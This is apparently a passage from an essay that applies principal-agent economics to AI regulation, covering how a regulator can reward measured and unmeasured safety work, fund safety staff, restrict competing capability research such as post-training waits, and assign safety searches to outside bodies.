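The regulator should pay more for measured safety work than that work is worth if customers overpay for capability by more than the value of a unit of unmeasured safety work. Otherwise, it should pay less than the measured work is worth.

In a numerical example, γ is 0.25 and each kind of work is worth 1 per unit. The company's own motive for doing unmeasured work lowers its cost by 0.9 per unit of that work.

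| Customers' payment for capability | Best reward for measured safety | Capability effort | Measured safety effort | Unmeasured safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 2.87 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 3.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

When customers pay what capability work is worth, the regulator keeps the reward low to protect unmeasured work. As customers pay more for capability work, the regulator has to raise the reward to keep measured work at the same level, and unmeasured work shrinks. By the last row, no unmeasured work is left to protect, so the two-task formula applies again and the best reward jumps.

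Keeping the reward low would preserve little unmeasured work. If customers pay 3 and the regulator still pays 0.80, unmeasured effort is 0.16 instead of 0.07, but measured effort falls almost to zero. A regulator facing strong market demand for capability therefore gains little from weak safety rewards, unless it can also reduce that demand.

### Paying for staff as well as scores

A regulator could keep people in safety work without paying them mainly for points. Quebec's doctors are a rough model. They spent longer on each service after moving to a fixed daily payment plus a smaller fee per service. The daily payment gave them a reason to work that didn't depend on the number of services, and the smaller fee gave them less reason to hurry. But longer appointments aren't necessarily better, and the change doesn't show what would happen with no fee at all.

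A regulator of AI developers could similarly pay for each person assigned to safety and put low weights on the metrics. If each person could earn the company $500,000 a year by working on products, a payment slightly above that would keep all 100 people in safety work and cost just over $50 million a year.

The regulator would not have to cut the weights to zero if the developer cared somewhat about safety. In the earlier example, the developer put weight 0.8 on its score and 0.2 on true value, only 2 of its 100 people worked on U, and the true value was 15.4. If the regulator cuts the weight on the score to 0.1 and the developer's weight on true value stays at 0.2, about 41 people work on each of A and B and 18 on U. The true value is then 17.1, close to the maximum of 17.3.

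The weakness of this scheme is that the company decides which work counts as safety work, so it could collect the payment for work it would have done anyway, such as training on human feedback.

Checking this would require inspectors who understand the work. Amodei's second essay lists five principles for legislation, and one is that all frontier AI companies should host embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. He writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could check who works on what, and a regulator could use their judgement to reward good work that no metric captures.

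### Restricting the work that competes with safety

A regulator can restrict the alternatives to safety work instead of paying more for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom study an employer who can forbid some of an employee's personal activities. They assume that a complete ban is easier to enforce than a limit. For example, an office can enforce a ban on personal phone calls more easily than a limit of 2% of working hours.

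The employer should forbid an activity if the time it takes from the job is worth more than the activity itself. The more employees earn for extra work on the job, the less time they spend on other activities, and the more of those activities the employer can allow. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore expect a salesperson on commission to have more freedom during working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage.

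For example, an AI company might have 200 people who can work on either safety or a capability project. Safety work is worth $1 million per person, and t people on the project produce $8√t million for the company. If the company earns $800,000 for each person on safety, it assigns 25 people to the project. They produce $40 million, while their safety work would have been worth $25 million, so the regulator should allow the project.

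If safety work is hard to measure and earns the company only $400,000 per person, the company assigns 100 people to the project. They produce $80 million, but the lost safety work is worth $100 million, so a ban is now better than leaving the company free to choose. Limiting the project to 16 people would be better still, if the regulator could enforce that limit.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give a case in which the employer should forbid the more valuable of two personal activities, because it attracts too much of the employee's time. Some capability research could likewise be very useful and still be worth restricting, because the market draws too many people into it.

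A restriction also avoids the conflict between the two results on rewards, because it weakens the incentive to do capability work without strengthening the incentive to improve the metrics. In the example with three kinds of work, a complete ban on capability work leaves measured effort at 0.56 and unmeasured effort at 0.76 under the best reward, whatever customers would have paid. The total gain is 1.45, counting the lost capability work. Without the ban, it is 1.52 if customers pay 1 for capability and 0.72 if they pay 2.

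A complete ban is an extreme case, and Amodei considers a pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable. His second essay proposes a narrower restriction, under which a company that develops a much more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. He suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research aimed at improving future models. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may grow longer. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) links the gap between the 14 days and the longer wait he recommends to pressure from investors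 to release models. A company that restricts only itself can fall behind its competitors, which is a reason for a regulator to apply the same wait to every developer.

The wait restricts only the use of the new model, so Anthropic's engineers can continue capability research with older models or postpone some of it for two weeks. The rule would shift effort towards safety mainly if the company used the new model for safety research in the meantime. An inspector would also have to decide which research counts as improving capabilities, and some work improves both capabilities and safety.

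Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much such waits would slow AI development. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. They measure time gained, which a company could spend on its metrics as easily as on unmeasured safety work.

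### Giving unmeasured work to someone else

A school could have one teacher cover basic skills and another cover higher-order thinking. It could then pay the first a bonus for test scores without drawing effort away from higher-order thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom develop this idea in their Proposition 6, where an employer divides many small tasks between two equally able workers, each of whom treats the tasks as perfect substitutes. The employer does best by giving one worker the tasks that are hardest to monitor and the other worker the easiest.

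Holmstrom and Milgrom rank the tasks by how noisy each task's measure is, relative to how strongly the measure responds to effort, divided by the amount of effort the task needs. Tasks above a certain level go to the first worker, who has weaker incentives and works less hard than the second. If the tasks were mixed, strong incentives for the easily measured ones would require equally strong incentives for the noisily measured ones, which would expose the workers to more risk.

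The benefit can be large when one task has no metric. The developer in the earlier example has 100 safety staff, who all work on A and B, for a value of 14.1. If ten of them move to a separate body that works only on U, the value rises to 16.6. Even if their work there is worth half as much because they no longer have full access to the company's models, the total is 15.0.

A separate team within the company may not be enough, because the theory requires two agents who each respond to their own incentives, and two teams in one company share managers who respond to the scorecard. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people to safety work shows how quickly managers can reassign staff, and they could move people back out of safety work just as quickly. The team would need a budget that managers cannot redirect, or a separate employer, such as a government institute or an independent evaluator.

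Some tasks are also hard to separate. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model overstates how freely an employer can group tasks into jobs, since the person who produces an item also affects its quality. Similarly, an outside body can look for unknown dangers in a model, but only the developer can change the model's training.

The developer may also do less if someone else takes responsibility. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a general-purpose AI developer and a specialist company that adapts its model for a particular use. The developer brings the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further. They share the revenue, which grows with the model's final level of safety, and each company's cost is proportional to the square of the safety it adds.

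Suppose the developer and the specialist share revenue equally and all the cost and revenue parameters are 1. Without regulation, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. If the regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.38, the developer stops investing in safety because it knows the specialist will have to reach 0.38 anyway, and the final level falls from 0.5 to 0.38. The developer's profit rises slightly, from 0.188 to 0.190, while the specialist's falls from 0.188 to 0.046.

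Laufer and colleagues prove that in this kind of model, for any fixed split of revenue that gives both companies a share, at least one weak requirement on the specialist backfires. Requirements on both companies can avoid this. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, the final level is 1 and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Each company benefits from more safety if the other also contributes, but without regulation neither can rely on the other to do so.

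This seems to conflict with Holmstrom and Milgrom's other result that an employer should never make two workers jointly responsible for the same task. But Holmstrom and Milgrom fix the total effort on each task and ask how to obtain it at the lowest cost. Laufer and colleagues let each company decide how much to do after considering what the other will do, which is closer to the situation of a developer and an outside safety body.

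The comparison is still inexact. In Laufer and colleagues' model, safety is a single number that the regulator can observe and enforce, so the model doesn't directly cover unmeasured work. An outside body searching for dangers also has no fixed level at which it stops, so if a developer cut its own search, the total would be smaller than it could have been. The developer may cut it anyway. If ten of its employees were looking for unknown dangers out of conviction and the government funded ten outsiders to do the same, the developer could move its ten to other work and leave the total unchanged.

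A regulator that pays for an outside search should therefore also require developers to maintain their own. It cannot require particular results, because no metric captures them, but it could require a minimum number of staff, a share of computing power, and access for the outside body to new models before release. Inspectors could check all three, although they would still have to judge whether the assigned staff were really searching.
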